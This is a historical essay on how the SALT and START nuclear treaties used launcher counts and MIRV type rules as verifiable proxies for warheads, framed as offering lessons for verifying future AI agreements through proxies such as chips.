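# How SALT and START Counted Launchers and Attributed Warheads, and What This Suggests for Verifying AI by Proxy

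## Why the treaties counted launchers when warheads were the concern

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969 and produced agreements on long-range nuclear weapons in 1972 and 1979. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed in 1991. Each government worried most about how many nuclear warheads the other could deliver, but neither could count warheads from outside the other's territory. The treaties therefore limited what satellites could photograph, mainly missile silos, submarines and bombers, and the later ones added rules for how many warheads to count for each.

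A silo used in this way is a proxy, an observable thing that a treaty counts or limits in place of the thing that matters, which outsiders cannot observe. Proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar difficulty, since chips and data centres are physical objects while the abilities of a rival's AI systems are hard to see. Baker (2023) studied the nuclear record for this reason in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He notes that the earliest US-Soviet limits relied on satellites and presumably spies, and that only later treaties added declarations and inspections.

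### Warheads, missiles and launchers

A warhead is the nuclear explosive. On a ballistic missile, each warhead sits inside its own reentry vehicle (RV), which carries it down through the atmosphere to its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) from a submarine. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that a missile is fired from. Heavy bombers, the third means of delivery, carry bombs or missiles and have the range to reach the other country.

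The first ICBMs carried one warhead each, so the number of launchers was then very nearly the number of missile warheads. The best figures for this period come from Smith's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), a study by several US agencies that Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent to the White House before the talks opened. It estimated that in mid-1969 the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and 1,065 ICBM warheads, with the small excess coming from launchers used for research and development. It estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,050 operational launchers and 1,182 warheads. Bombers never fitted this pattern, as the United States had 581 of them and 2,629 bomber warheads, or between four and five per aircraft.

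Engineers then broke the link for missiles too, first with the multiple reentry vehicle, a cluster of warheads that fall together on one target, and then with the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV. A MIRVed missile carries a small manoeuvring stage, often called a bus, which releases the warheads one at a time so each can go to a different target.

The Pentagon justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. Critics worried more about how MIRVs would change the incentives in a crisis. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With single-warhead missiles, it must use two missiles to destroy one, and it ends the exchange worse off. With six warheads on each missile, one missile can destroy three. After holding hearings in the summer of 1969, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs concluded in *Diplomatic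 and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) that MIRVs might increase the temptation to strike first.

### What could be seen from outside

The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from orbit since August 1960. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how the CORONA and GAMBIT satellites worked together. CORONA covered large areas at low resolution, but clearly enough to show buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks. GAMBIT, which followed in 1963, took close-up pictures of a few chosen sites, from which analysts could estimate a missile's range or a bomber's load. Both dropped their exposed film to earth in capsules. HEXAGON, which combined wide coverage with finer detail, entered service in 1971.

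These cameras suited the weapons of the time, because ICBM silos are large and fixed, and missile submarines spend months in shipyards and at piers. By 1968 US intelligence analysts were confident enough to state flatly that the Soviet Union had started no new ICBM complexes in the previous year. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* put Soviet forces on 1 October 1972 at 1,527 ICBM launchers, 516 SLBM launchers and 195 heavy bombers and tankers, based almost entirely on evidence collected from outside the country.

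The same cameras could not see into a missile's nose cone, so a missile in its silo looked the same whether it carried one warhead or ten. In July 1969, Frank Perez of the State Department's intelligence bureau drafted a study for the White House, *The Technological Consequences of a MIRV Flight Ban*. He wrote that if the Soviet Union finished developing MIRVs, there was little prospect of finding out how many deployed missiles carried them without highly intrusive inspection on the ground.

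Smith's study group thought that the Soviet Union might deploy 100 to 300 mobile ICBMs before the United States detected them, and that it could put ICBMs into silos built for shorter-range missiles with little risk of discovery. The National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that ran the satellites, worried that negotiators expected too much of its systems. According to The Space Review, the office's representatives spent part of the talks trying to tone down the optimism in other agencies' drafts.

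Inspectors could in principle have counted the warheads by having the covers taken off missiles. But US officials thought Moscow would very probably refuse any inspection on its territory. Washington had also weakened its bargaining position by telling the Soviet government in 1967–68 that it would place "maximum reliance" on national means of verification. Smith's study group advised against a long campaign for inspection because it would prolong the negotiations when a quick agreement was worth more. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs heard that even the United States might balk at opening its missiles to foreign inspectors.

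That left what the treaties call national technical means (NTM), meaning a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, used to check compliance without entering the other state's territory. The phrase grew out of the test-ban talks of 1961, where delegates spoke of "existing means of detection". According to an official history released by the National Reconnaissance Office, Soviet negotiators added the word "technical". Neither government openly discussed its spy satellites, and the vague wording let both rely on them in a treaty without admitting that they existed. In May 1969 the head of NASA proposed a separate, unclassified satellite for treaty monitoring, partly to get round this secrecy, but the administration did not take up the proposal.

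### The 1972 freeze on launchers

In 1967–68, the United States told the Soviet Union that a limit should apply to launchers rather than missiles to simplify verification. Smith's study group kept launchers as the unit because a state's ability to strike depended more on how many missiles it could fire at once than on how many it had in storage, and because outsiders could count launchers but could not accurately count missiles. The group set aside production limits for most weapons because checking them would have required inspectors in factories.

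President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the resulting Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with a treaty limiting missile defences. Article I, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text*, prohibited starting construction of new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. It set no number, so each side kept the silos it had built or was building, which meant 1,054 for the United States and roughly 1,600 for the Soviet Union. A protocol allowed the United States up to 710 SLBM launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62, but launchers above a baseline of 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union had to replace older ones. The agreement was to last five years.

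Under Article V, each party would check compliance by its own NTM and would not interfere with the other's, which in practice protected the satellites. Neither would use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification, although existing construction, assembly and overhaul practices could continue. These undertakings required little of the two governments, and without them each side could have counted from orbit only as long as the other tolerated it.

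The agreement left out several things. It didn't cover bombers because the Soviet side wanted to include every US aircraft that could reach Soviet territory, including tactical aircraft in Europe, and the United States refused. Its articles didn't mention mobile ICBMs, and the US delegation could only announce that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. Most important, Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace the missiles in the launchers they kept. An agreed statement limited increases in silo dimensions to 10–15 per cent, but no clause limited what the missiles carried.

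### More warheads in the same silos

US officials knew that the freeze on launchers let them add warheads. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office wrote to prepare the administration's defence of the agreement, listed this as an advantage. The new Minuteman III missile would "double the effective size" of the Minuteman force, from about 1,100 reentry vehicles to about 2,100.

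The US ICBM force had 1,054 missiles, of which 1,000 were Minuteman missiles and 54 were older Titans. In 1969 the Pentagon planned to convert 514 Minuteman silos to Minuteman III, which carries three warheads. Those silos would have held 1,542 warheads, and the other 540 ICBMs one each, for a total of 2,082. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) gives about 2,200 ICBM warheads once the deployment was complete in the mid-1970s. The new missile went into existing silos after some internal changes, so the number of launchers stayed the same.

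The multiplication was larger at sea. The navy planned to refit 31 of its 41 missile submarines, each with 16 tubes, for the Poseidon missile. Kissinger's office assumed ten separately aimed warheads per missile, which would raise the total on those submarines from 496, one per tube, to almost 5,000.

By 1972 the Soviet Union had the higher launcher ceilings, but the United States had more warheads. Critics in Washington attacked the agreement for conceding superiority. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes the administration's private answer, a June 1972 letter from Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Haig compared about 5,900 US warheads with 3,700 Soviet ones. Both comparisons were correct, but a reader who knew only the treaty's launcher numbers would have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union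 led in warheads.

The US advantage depended on the Soviet Union not deploying MIRVed missiles too, but it soon did. Working from Soviet archives, Podvig dates the first deployment to 1974, two years into the five-year freeze. Three new missile types carried four, six and eight warheads in their original versions. By 1978–79, the Soviet Union had almost 500 MIRVed ICBMs with more than 3,000 warheads. This growth was hard to see from a launcher count. Podvig's yearly table lists 1,416 modern Soviet ICBM launchers in both 1976 and 1979, while the number of MIRVed missiles among them rose from about 200 to almost 500.

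In the United States this produced the fear that critics of MIRVs had predicted. By the late 1970s analysts commonly assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of US ICBMs by firing about 210 of its 1,400. Podvig's evidence indicates that they badly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and that the real danger was much smaller. But the arithmetic behind the fear was sound, because one missile carrying several sufficiently accurate warheads could destroy several missiles on the ground, and a limit on launchers could not change that.

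### The missed ban on MIRV tests

A ban on MIRV flight tests might have avoided this problem. Outsiders cannot see MIRVs on a deployed missile, but during a test they can use radar and other sensors to track the warheads as they separate in flight. The ban would have had to come early, because once a state had tested enough to trust its design, it could deploy MIRVs in secret, and its rival would have to assume that it had.

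Officials argued over whether such a ban could be verified. Supporters argued that it could, because a serious programme needs many tests. The United States had scheduled 52 tests for its own two systems and had flown 14 by June 1969. Smith's study group judged that a Soviet programme aiming at high accuracy or widely separated targets would need comparable testing, and that US sensors would very probably identify it at least a year before the weapon entered service. Supporters told the House subcommittee that the United States would run virtually no risk. The subcommittee found no firm evidence that either side had passed the point of no return.

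One objection was that the Soviet Union might develop MIRVs undetected, and Smith's group put the chance of this at 50 per cent for submarine missiles. Witnesses told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that a cheat might try to hide tests by releasing only one warhead in each, flying them deep inside Soviet territory where US sensors had a partial view, or surrounding them with clouds of radar-reflecting chaff. A minority of officials thought that a state willing to accept more risk and expense could develop MIRVs with no recognisable tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted on inspections. Some also worried that the effects would be unequal, because Congress would never pay for secret US tests and the Soviet government faced no such obstacle.

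Even defining the forbidden act was hard. Perez concluded that a ban would have to cover every kind of multiple warhead, manoeuvring warheads, the mechanisms that release them and some decoys. He thought agreed test ranges, advance notice and continued transmission of telemetry, the radio data a missile sends during flight, would make the job easier. A ban on releasing several objects in space would also have covered the reconnaissance satellites meant to enforce it, because CORONA and GAMBIT each released two film capsules and HEXAGON would release four. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office compared the capsules with warheads by weight, drag, propulsion and time of release. According to The Space Review, he found no difference distinctive enough to write into a treaty. A colleague's memo on the National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals*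 (1969) shows that at least one senior official was unhappy with this failure.

Most of these objections apply to a small or crude programme. A force of MIRVs accurate enough to destroy silos was the kind that threatened stability, but it also needed the most testing and was therefore the hardest to hide. According to the same study, the submarine missiles that the Soviet Union might have developed unseen were not accurate enough at the time to attack silos. On balance, a test ban seems to have been verifiable to a useful degree in 1969, though not with the certainty its opponents demanded. Soviet planners, however, would have had to trust that the United States, which was already well into its tests, had stopped short of a usable weapon.

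In April 1970 the US delegation proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, on condition of on-site inspection. The Soviet delegation proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, with no inspection. Neither side proposed a test ban that each would monitor by its own means, which was the only kind of ban that the available sensors could have verified.

Kieninger argues that the White House added the inspection demand so that Moscow would say no. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, believed the same, according to the arms control analyst Michael Krepon in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Krepon's later essay *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) concludes that a flight-test ban could have been monitored without inspectors and that hard-liners in both capitals wanted the weapon. The Soviet proposal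 partly supports this, since it left flight tests unrestricted and would have let Soviet engineers catch up. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I but doubted that the Pentagon or the Soviet Union would have accepted a ban. Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he "had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully".

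### From photograph to launcher, and from launcher to warheads

Once both sides had MIRVs, anyone who wanted to verify a limit on warheads by satellite had to make two inferences. First, an analyst had to conclude from images that a shape was an ICBM silo or submarine tube of a kind the treaty limited, and that no others were hidden elsewhere. The 1972 agreement supported this inference fairly well because it protected satellites, banned concealment and relied on large fixed objects. Mobile missiles would make the inference harder, as would different kinds of silos that looked the same from above.

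The second inference runs from the launcher to the warheads on its missile. The 1972 agreement provided no way to make this inference, and better cameras would not have helped. The two sides had to agree on a convention. Several had been suggested before the talks began. The House subcommittee heard proposals to limit silo size or throw-weight (the combined weight of a missile's reentry vehicles, the devices that release and target them, and its decoys and other aids to penetrating defences). Some officials in Smith's study group expected each side to assume that the other had fitted as many warheads as it could. According to Kissinger (1975) in *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues*, Soviet negotiators had made "a major move" by July 1975 on how to count missiles tested with both single and multiple warheads. SALT II turned this into a rule for whole missile types.

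Assuming the wrong number of warheads per missile can cause a much larger error than missing a launcher. An analyst who overlooks one silo misses perhaps ten warheads. If the analyst counts all 1,000 silos correctly but assumes each missile carries one warhead when it carries three, the estimate is 2,000 warheads too low.

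## How one flight test made a whole missile type count as multiple-warhead

The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, set separate limits on launchers of MIRVed missiles, which the 1972 freeze had not done. Each government therefore needed a way to tell which of the other's launchers fell under those limits. Photographs could not show this, so the negotiators relied on flight tests, in which outsiders could observe MIRVs. Once a state had tested a missile type with MIRVs, every deployed missile of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it actually carried. This is a type rule, which treats every item of a type as having the most threatening feature shown by any of them.

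### From a test flight to a count of launchers

The rule is in paragraph 5 of Article II and in the agreed statements and common understandings that the two leaders signed with the treaty. Under these texts, which appear side by side in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), a number of launchers follows from a test flight in two steps.

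The first step is to classify the missile type. A type counts as MIRVed if a state has flight-tested it "with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles", even if the state has also tested it with a single reentry vehicle. Reentry vehicles are independently targetable if, after they separate from the booster, a bus or devices on the vehicles themselves steer them to separate aim points along unrelated trajectories. The definition also covers any other device that might do this in future. It excludes the older clusters of warheads that fall together on one target.

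The second step classified the launcher. If a state had developed and tested a launcher for MIRVed missiles, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of MIRVed missiles, except those used for tests and training. A launcher met this condition as soon as it contained or fired a MIRVed missile. If a state had 300 silos of one type and put MIRVed missiles in 200 of them, all 300 counted, and the treaty total was 100 too high. The negotiators accepted overcounts because an overcount could not lead either side to underestimate the other. An undercount, the more dangerous error, required a state to deploy MIRVs on a missile type it had never tested with them.

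The treaty named the types that already qualified. The US types were the Minuteman III ICBM and the Poseidon and Trident C-4 submarine missiles. The Soviet types were three ICBMs, which the United States called the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, and one submarine missile, the SS-N-18. The entries for all four Soviet missiles record tests with a single RV as well as with MIRVs, while the US entries mention only MIRVs. When the treaty was signed, the words about single-RV tests therefore affected only the Soviet Union. Each side had to announce later MIRVed types in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled compliance questions.

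The negotiators used the same reasoning elsewhere in the treaty. For example, if a cruise missile flew more than 600 km even once, all missiles of its type counted as long-range, except shorter-range ones with a visibly different design.

At this stage the rule only classified each launcher as multiple-warhead or not, and the number of warheads to assume for each type was a separate question. The classification mattered because Articles III and V set several nested ceilings.

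| Ceiling | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 from 1 January 1981 | Launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs, heavy bombers, and ballistic missiles carried by aircraft with a range over 600 km |
| 1,320 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs and SLBMs, MIRVed ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, and heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range over 600 km |
| 1,200 | The same, without the bombers |
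| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs |

A silo classed as MIRVed therefore counted toward every ceiling in the table. Leaving a single warhead on the missile inside did not change the count, so the owner had some reason to fit MIRVs to every missile of that type. A state that wanted single-warhead missiles outside the lower ceilings had to keep or develop a type it had never tested with MIRVs.

### Why one test and not five

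Two of these figures date from November 1974, when President Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed to a limit of 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which up to 1,320 could be MIRVed missiles. The public statement, the *Vladivostok Agreement*, gave each limit only as "a certain agreed aggregate number". It also did not specify how either side would recognise a MIRVed missile.

Ford's National Security Council took up that question on 29 January 1975, two days before the negotiations resumed in Geneva. Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, presented thirteen candidate rules from an interagency group called the Verification Panel. The Panel had rated five as highly desirable, four as desirable but of lower priority, and four as probably more trouble than they were worth. It had concluded that even the most elaborate rules could not guard against every problem likely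 to arise by the mid-1980s. Kissinger therefore wanted the delegation to begin by describing the problems and asking for Soviet ideas, and to reveal the US position gradually.

The first of the highly desirable rules, and the one that ended up in the treaty, was that any missile type tested with MIRVs would count as MIRVed when deployed, even if a single-warhead version also existed. The Panel then had to decide how many MIRV tests to allow before the rule applied. It estimated that a full development programme needed 15 to 20 flights, so allowing a few might have seemed harmless. Kissinger told the meeting that he had at first thought more than one test would be acceptable.

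The Panel objected that a state could supplement its permitted MIRV tests with flights that didn't count as MIRV tests. If five tests were allowed, a state could first put a bus on its missile and fly it ten or fifteen times, releasing only one warhead each time. Each flight would teach its engineers something about how the bus steers and releases a warhead. The state could then release several warheads on each of its five permitted tests and fully develop a MIRV system, while the missile still counted as having one warhead.

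The United States could have closed this gap by defining a MIRV test to include flights on which a bus releases a single warhead. The Panel wanted to avoid the complicated arguments over definitions that would follow, and a threshold of one test made them unnecessary. It also seemed to place no burden on an honest state, because a government that plans a single-warhead missile has no reason to test it with MIRVs. When Ford asked whether the test had to succeed, Kissinger replied that a single MIRV test would count. But he said that if the Soviet side made a fuss, he might come back to Ford and propose allowing up to five tests.

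The argument for one test is good but has a gap. A state could release only one warhead on every flight and so never conduct a first MIRV test, a trick that witnesses had described to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in 1969. The threshold did not prevent this, but a state that did it would have to deploy its MIRVs without ever having seen the whole system work, and few military planners would want to rely on such a weapon.

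The rule also put a state at a disadvantage if it had already tested a missile in both single-warhead and MIRVed versions. Soviet engineers had developed both versions of the SS-18, the heaviest of their new ICBMs, and the Panel saw no way to tell which version a silo held. Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, said at the meeting that the SS-18s deployed so far were probably all single-warhead missiles. US officials were therefore proposing to count these missiles as MIRVed even though the CIA believed they were not. Kissinger expected the Soviet side to object and thought it was up to them to suggest something better.

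### Silos, submarines and the way back

A flight test showed what a missile type could do, but not where missiles of that type were deployed. To locate MIRVed ICBMs, analysts relied on construction work at silos. The Panel believed that the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 all required changes to existing silos that US satellites could identify. Its second highly desirable rule therefore counted every silo of a type that a state had modified to take MIRVed missiles.

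Submarines gave no such warning. The Panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 420 launch tubes on its Delta-class submarines and to develop a MIRVed missile that would fit them. After the first such missile went to sea, any of those tubes might hold one, so the third rule counted every tube in a class of submarines as soon as one submarine in the class was MIRVed. If applied immediately, the rule would have used up almost a third of the Soviet allowance of 1,320, perhaps because of a single converted submarine.

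US officials knew this was harsh. They were willing to phase the count in at 200 tubes a year, since Soviet shipyards could not convert 420 in the first year. Kissinger doubted Moscow wanted so many, because Brezhnev had told him Soviet submarine missiles were not very good. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRVed submarine missile. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, thought the United States would eventually have to fall back, perhaps to counting only a longer version of the Delta, though Kissinger did not know how analysts would tell the two versions apart.

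Article II of the finished treaty refers to types of launcher, not classes of submarine. If a state built or converted submarines after the treaty entered into force, it also had to make those with MIRVed missiles distinguishable from those without by externally observable design features. Conversion and construction programmes already under way were exempt.

The fourth rule covered a state that wanted to remove MIRVs it had already deployed. Late in the ten-year period, Soviet planners might want fewer MIRVed ICBMs and more MIRVed missiles at sea, within the same total of 1,320. They would have to show that the old silos no longer held MIRVed missiles, which was no easier to verify than whether the silos had held them in the first place. The Panel therefore proposed that a launcher, once counted as MIRVed, would always count unless its owner dismantled it, destroyed it or converted it under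 procedures that both sides had agreed. The Panel could see no procedure for a silo short of dismantling or destroying it.

This was awkward for the United States too. Schlesinger pointed out that it might one day want to move MIRVs from Minuteman silos to submarines without destroying the silos, and he asked the delegation to stress agreed procedures rather than destruction. Earlier in the meeting, his deputy, William Clements, had said that if a planned deployment of Minuteman III missiles began, "we can always pull them out later". Ford reminded him that, under one of the rules they were discussing, a silo that had been MIRVed would continue to count.

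The fifth rule extended the ban on interfering with national technical means to cover verification of the MIRV limits. Kissinger did not want to raise the encryption of missile telemetry under this rule, because he would have had to reveal how much the United States learned from the telemetry.

### Rules that would have caught American missiles

The four lower-priority rules were mostly meant to close gaps in the first five. One would have counted any single-warhead silo as multiple-warhead if it was made deeper or wider. An older Soviet silo built for the SS-11 might need to be only a few feet deeper to hold an SS-17, and Soviet engineers could say they were just strengthening it against attack. Kissinger thought the United States might accept some strengthening but would have to count a silo once the digging started. A complete ban on changes to such silos was out of the question because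 it would have interfered with American improvements. A similar rule covered submarine launch tubes, partly to keep the Soviet Union from adapting its older Yankee-class submarines unnoticed.

Another proposal would have counted all the launchers in a missile field if any of them was MIRVed, but the United States planned to have a mixed field. The last proposal in this group would have counted silos wherever a state changed its operating procedures or ground support equipment, because secretly putting MIRVed missiles into ordinary silos would probably require such changes. Schlesinger objected that the United States might want to change its own equipment.

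The Panel rejected two further rules because the dangers they addressed seemed too unlikely to justify a negotiation. The first danger was that the Soviet Union might covertly turn its older clustered warheads into true MIRVs, and the second was that it might deploy a MIRVed medium-range missile on the same mobile launchers as an ICBM. A rule against moving test ranges would have helped US sensors keep collecting data, but the Panel did not expect Moscow to agree, and the rule might have hampered American tests.

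The remaining proposal was to count every launcher large enough to hold a newly tested MIRVed missile. This had advantages for verification because analysts can measure a silo from photographs. The second rule relied on modifications, so it would have failed if the Soviet Union had developed a MIRVed missile that fitted unmodified SS-11 silos, since analysts would have had no construction work to look for.

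The United States rejected the size rule because of its own silos. Kissinger joked that the rule would be fine if Alexis Johnson, the chief negotiator, could get it applied only to the Soviet side. Minuteman III silos looked the same from outside as those of the single-warhead Minuteman II, and American engineers were designing the next ICBM, the MX, to fit existing silos too. A rule based on size would have counted all 1,000 Minuteman silos, although the Pentagon planned to put MIRVs in only 550. Adding the 496 tubes on the Poseidon submarines would have brought the American total to 1,496 instead of 1,046 and put it 176 over the Vladivostok limit.

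Similarly, among the rules that survived, counting modified silos was demanding for the Soviet Union but not for the United States, which had not needed visible modifications. Kissinger said of the other rules that they "apply only to them and none to us", and suspected that this was why the Joint Chiefs had accepted them. He was exaggerating, since a few minutes later he warned that the Soviet side would apply every rule to the United States and could start by counting a thousand Minuteman silos. But the papers show that American officials chose rules partly for how well they would detect Soviet MIRVs and partly for how few American launchers they would wrongly include.

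The high ceiling made the remaining gaps easier to tolerate. Duckett observed that with so many MIRVed missiles permitted, the Soviet Union had no real motive to hide more, but that this would change if the two sides negotiated reductions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, thought that only large-scale cheating could matter militarily and that Soviet MIRVed forces would stay well below 1,320 until at least 1980, according to the minutes attached to Kissinger's papers for the July meeting.

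### How Moscow came to accept the rule

After the January meeting, US officials settled on four problems to raise in Geneva, which Scowcroft (1975) listed in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. They corresponded to the first four rules, on missile types, modified silos, submarine classes, and launchers once counted as MIRVed. Two of Kissinger's advisers, Sonnenfeldt and Hyland, wanted the answers in writing. In *Your Meeting With Gromyko*, their briefing for his February talks with the Soviet foreign minister, they suggested a separate protocol. Moscow could keep it unpublished, but the administration needed precise rules to satisfy sceptics in Congress.

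The Soviet delegation at first held that existing national technical means were adequate, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for 5 March 1975. The United States was about to present a draft treaty with its counting rules in a protocol, but it let the Soviet side name some other feature by which satellites could distinguish a MIRVed missile. Kissinger saw one consolation in the Soviet position, that Moscow would probably not press the United States about its identical Minuteman silos.

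In May, Kissinger met Gromyko in Vienna. By then the United States had offered an exception for the SS-18, under which the Soviet Union could deploy single-warhead missiles in some areas and MIRVed ones in others, and only the second group would count. Gromyko turned this down. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that he suspected Washington was starting to introduce elements of international control into an agreement that relied only on national means. He also repeated that his government had always rejected the principle that one test should decide the status of a whole type.

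Kissinger answered that the Soviet Union knew its own missiles better than anyone else, so it had to accept the rule or offer another plausible test that outsiders could apply. He said it would not be enough to paint a green cross on a warhead and call it single. Gromyko asked whether the Soviets were expected to open the warhead and let the Americans look. The exchange shows why the type rule was in the end easier for Moscow than the alternatives. The Soviet Union would lose the right to count some SS-18s as single-warhead missiles, but it would not have to open its missiles to inspectors or confine them to agreed areas.

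Gromyko accepted the rule in Geneva on 10 July 1975. According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Gromyko Memcons* (1975), he agreed to count toward the 1,320 limit every missile of the types his country had tested with MIRVs, specifically the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. Kissinger asked whether this included missiles deployed with a single warhead, and Gromyko said yes. The same principle would apply to submarine missiles and to both countries.

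Gromyko attached two conditions. Under the first, either side could replace an old single-warhead missile with a new one and count the new one as single-warhead, as long as it had tested that type with only one warhead. This followed from the rule, and Kissinger saw no problem with it. But it meant that the count would depend heavily on whether a missile was a new type or a variant of an old one.

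The second condition required a much larger concession. Gromyko said that his acceptance was "organically" linked to limits on cruise missiles, the small pilotless aircraft in which the United States had a technical lead. Every cruise missile with a range over 600 km carried on a bomber would count against the total of 2,400. The agreement would ban cruise missiles above that range on ships, transport aircraft and all submarines other than those built for ballistic missiles, and would ban land-based cruise missiles of intercontinental range. Gromyko compared leaving cruise missiles out of the agreement to damming a stream and letting the water break through on either side. The United States wanted long-range cruise missiles so that its bombers could attack from beyond the reach of improved Soviet air defences, and Kissinger promised only to study the proposal.

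He was pleased with the first half of the bargain. In a report to Ford sent through his deputy, Scowcroft (*Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*), he said that the Soviet side had in essence accepted the American counting rules, and that the proposals clearly reflected major deliberation in the Politburo. Gromyko had called the decision very difficult. But the concession was limited, because the Soviet Union had 308 heavy ICBMs and the rule could not overcount them by more than that, even if it had planned to keep many SS-18s with single warheads. Fred Ikle, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had already suggested in January that Soviet planners might in time fit MIRVs to their single-warhead SS-18s, which would eliminate the overcount.

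The papers for the National Security Council meeting of 25 July left one problem unsolved. If the Soviet Union put MIRVs on only part of a submarine class, the United States might still be unable to tell which boats had them. Kissinger considered this too technical for Ford to discuss with Brezhnev and passed it to the delegations in Geneva.

The link to cruise missiles held up the larger agreement. In early 1976 Kissinger explored a deal that would put off the questions of cruise missiles and the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told him that Moscow could not possibly accept the MIRV counting rule without limits on cruise missiles, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* from that January. Dobrynin was speaking without instructions, but Kissinger confirmed to Ford that the Soviets had attached this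 condition from the start.

The 1979 treaty still linked cruise missiles to MIRVed missiles, but on easier terms for the United States. Each bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as one towards the ceiling of 1,320, which also covered MIRVed missiles. The treaty did not count each cruise missile towards the ceiling of 2,400, which Gromyko had proposed doing.

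## Silos that could not be told apart

Gromyko's concession of July 1975 settled how to count a missile type that had flown with MIRVs. Colby told the National Security Council that month that such an agreement would remove a major ambiguity, according to the minutes among Kissinger's papers. Another ambiguity remained, because a silo built for a MIRVed missile could also hold an older missile without MIRVs. The Soviet Union had such silos in two missile fields, and the United States was preparing a mixed field in Montana.

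### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The two Soviet fields, both in Ukraine, had a total of 180 launchers. At the end of September 1976, Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that all 180 were of the type American analysts associated with the SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others SS-11s, which did not count as MIRVed, but there was "no hard evidence on the mix".

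American officials had spent much of 1975 worrying that a new missile might be hidden in an old silo. Here the problem was the opposite, because analysts could recognise the silo but could not tell from it which missile was inside. The two steps of the type rule also led to different results, since the SS-11 was not a MIRVed missile but sat in a type of launcher made for one.

The US delegation in Geneva had asked detailed questions about both fields by name. The Soviet delegation replied that it would count every launcher of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 towards the limit of 1,320, except those at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, which had to be a special case. It added that more of the launchers there held missiles without MIRVs than with them. Iklé thought this was a major step forward in the talks. Soviet leaders had accepted the rule for missiles, but their delegation had never before accepted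 the American position on launchers. The answer also suggested that SS-11s in SS-19 silos were a problem at only two fields.

If most of the 180 launchers held missiles without MIRVs, as the Soviet delegation said, then at least 91 did and at most 89 held SS-19s. Counting every launcher toward the treaty total would therefore have made it at least 91 too high. Neither Iklé's memorandum nor the records of the talks that followed give the exact mix, and American analysts could not check the Soviet statement on which these figures depend. Exempting both fields would have caused the more dangerous error, leaving up to 89 MIRVed missiles uncounted if the statement was true and possibly more if it was false.

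A year later, on 23 September 1977, President Carter met Gromyko in Washington and offered to let the Soviet Union keep its 308 modern heavy missiles. He also accepted a ceiling of 820 on launchers of MIRVed ICBMs, a figure Gromyko had proposed the day before, but said it would have to include the launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The Soviet account of the meeting, *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), also has Gromyko listing the type rule among his government's big concessions. Carter answered that the rule benefited both sides, because without it they would have to check every missile for MIRVs.

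Gromyko returned a few days later with Moscow's reply, which the State Department recorded. He called the question "artificially contrived". He said that MIRVed launchers had distinctive features that were not hidden and that he was convinced American satellites could see them, but he did not say what the features were. The Soviet Union would nevertheless count all the launchers in both areas towards the 820. He explained that it had taken account of Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on MIRVed heavy missiles. He described the decision as painful, and before leaving he again asked Carter to appreciate what it had meant.

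His complaint points to a weakness in this way of counting. If every launcher that the other side cannot identify counts as MIRVed, that side gains by claiming that it cannot identify launchers. Gromyko raised the same suspicion when Carter said that the United States could not be sure whether a new missile under test had MIRVs. He asked since when the United States had been a technically underdeveloped country. Carter explained that a state could test a new missile and later fit it with MIRVs it had already tested on another. Iklé's secret memorandum suggests that the American uncertainty about the two fields was genuine, at least in 1976, but Moscow had no way to know this.

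SALT II recorded the outcome in the Fourth Common Understanding to paragraph 5 of Article II. That understanding counts all ICBM launchers in the two areas towards the ceilings on MIRVed systems. The wording leaves out what the silos held and why they were counted, so neither government had to give up its view of what satellites could see.

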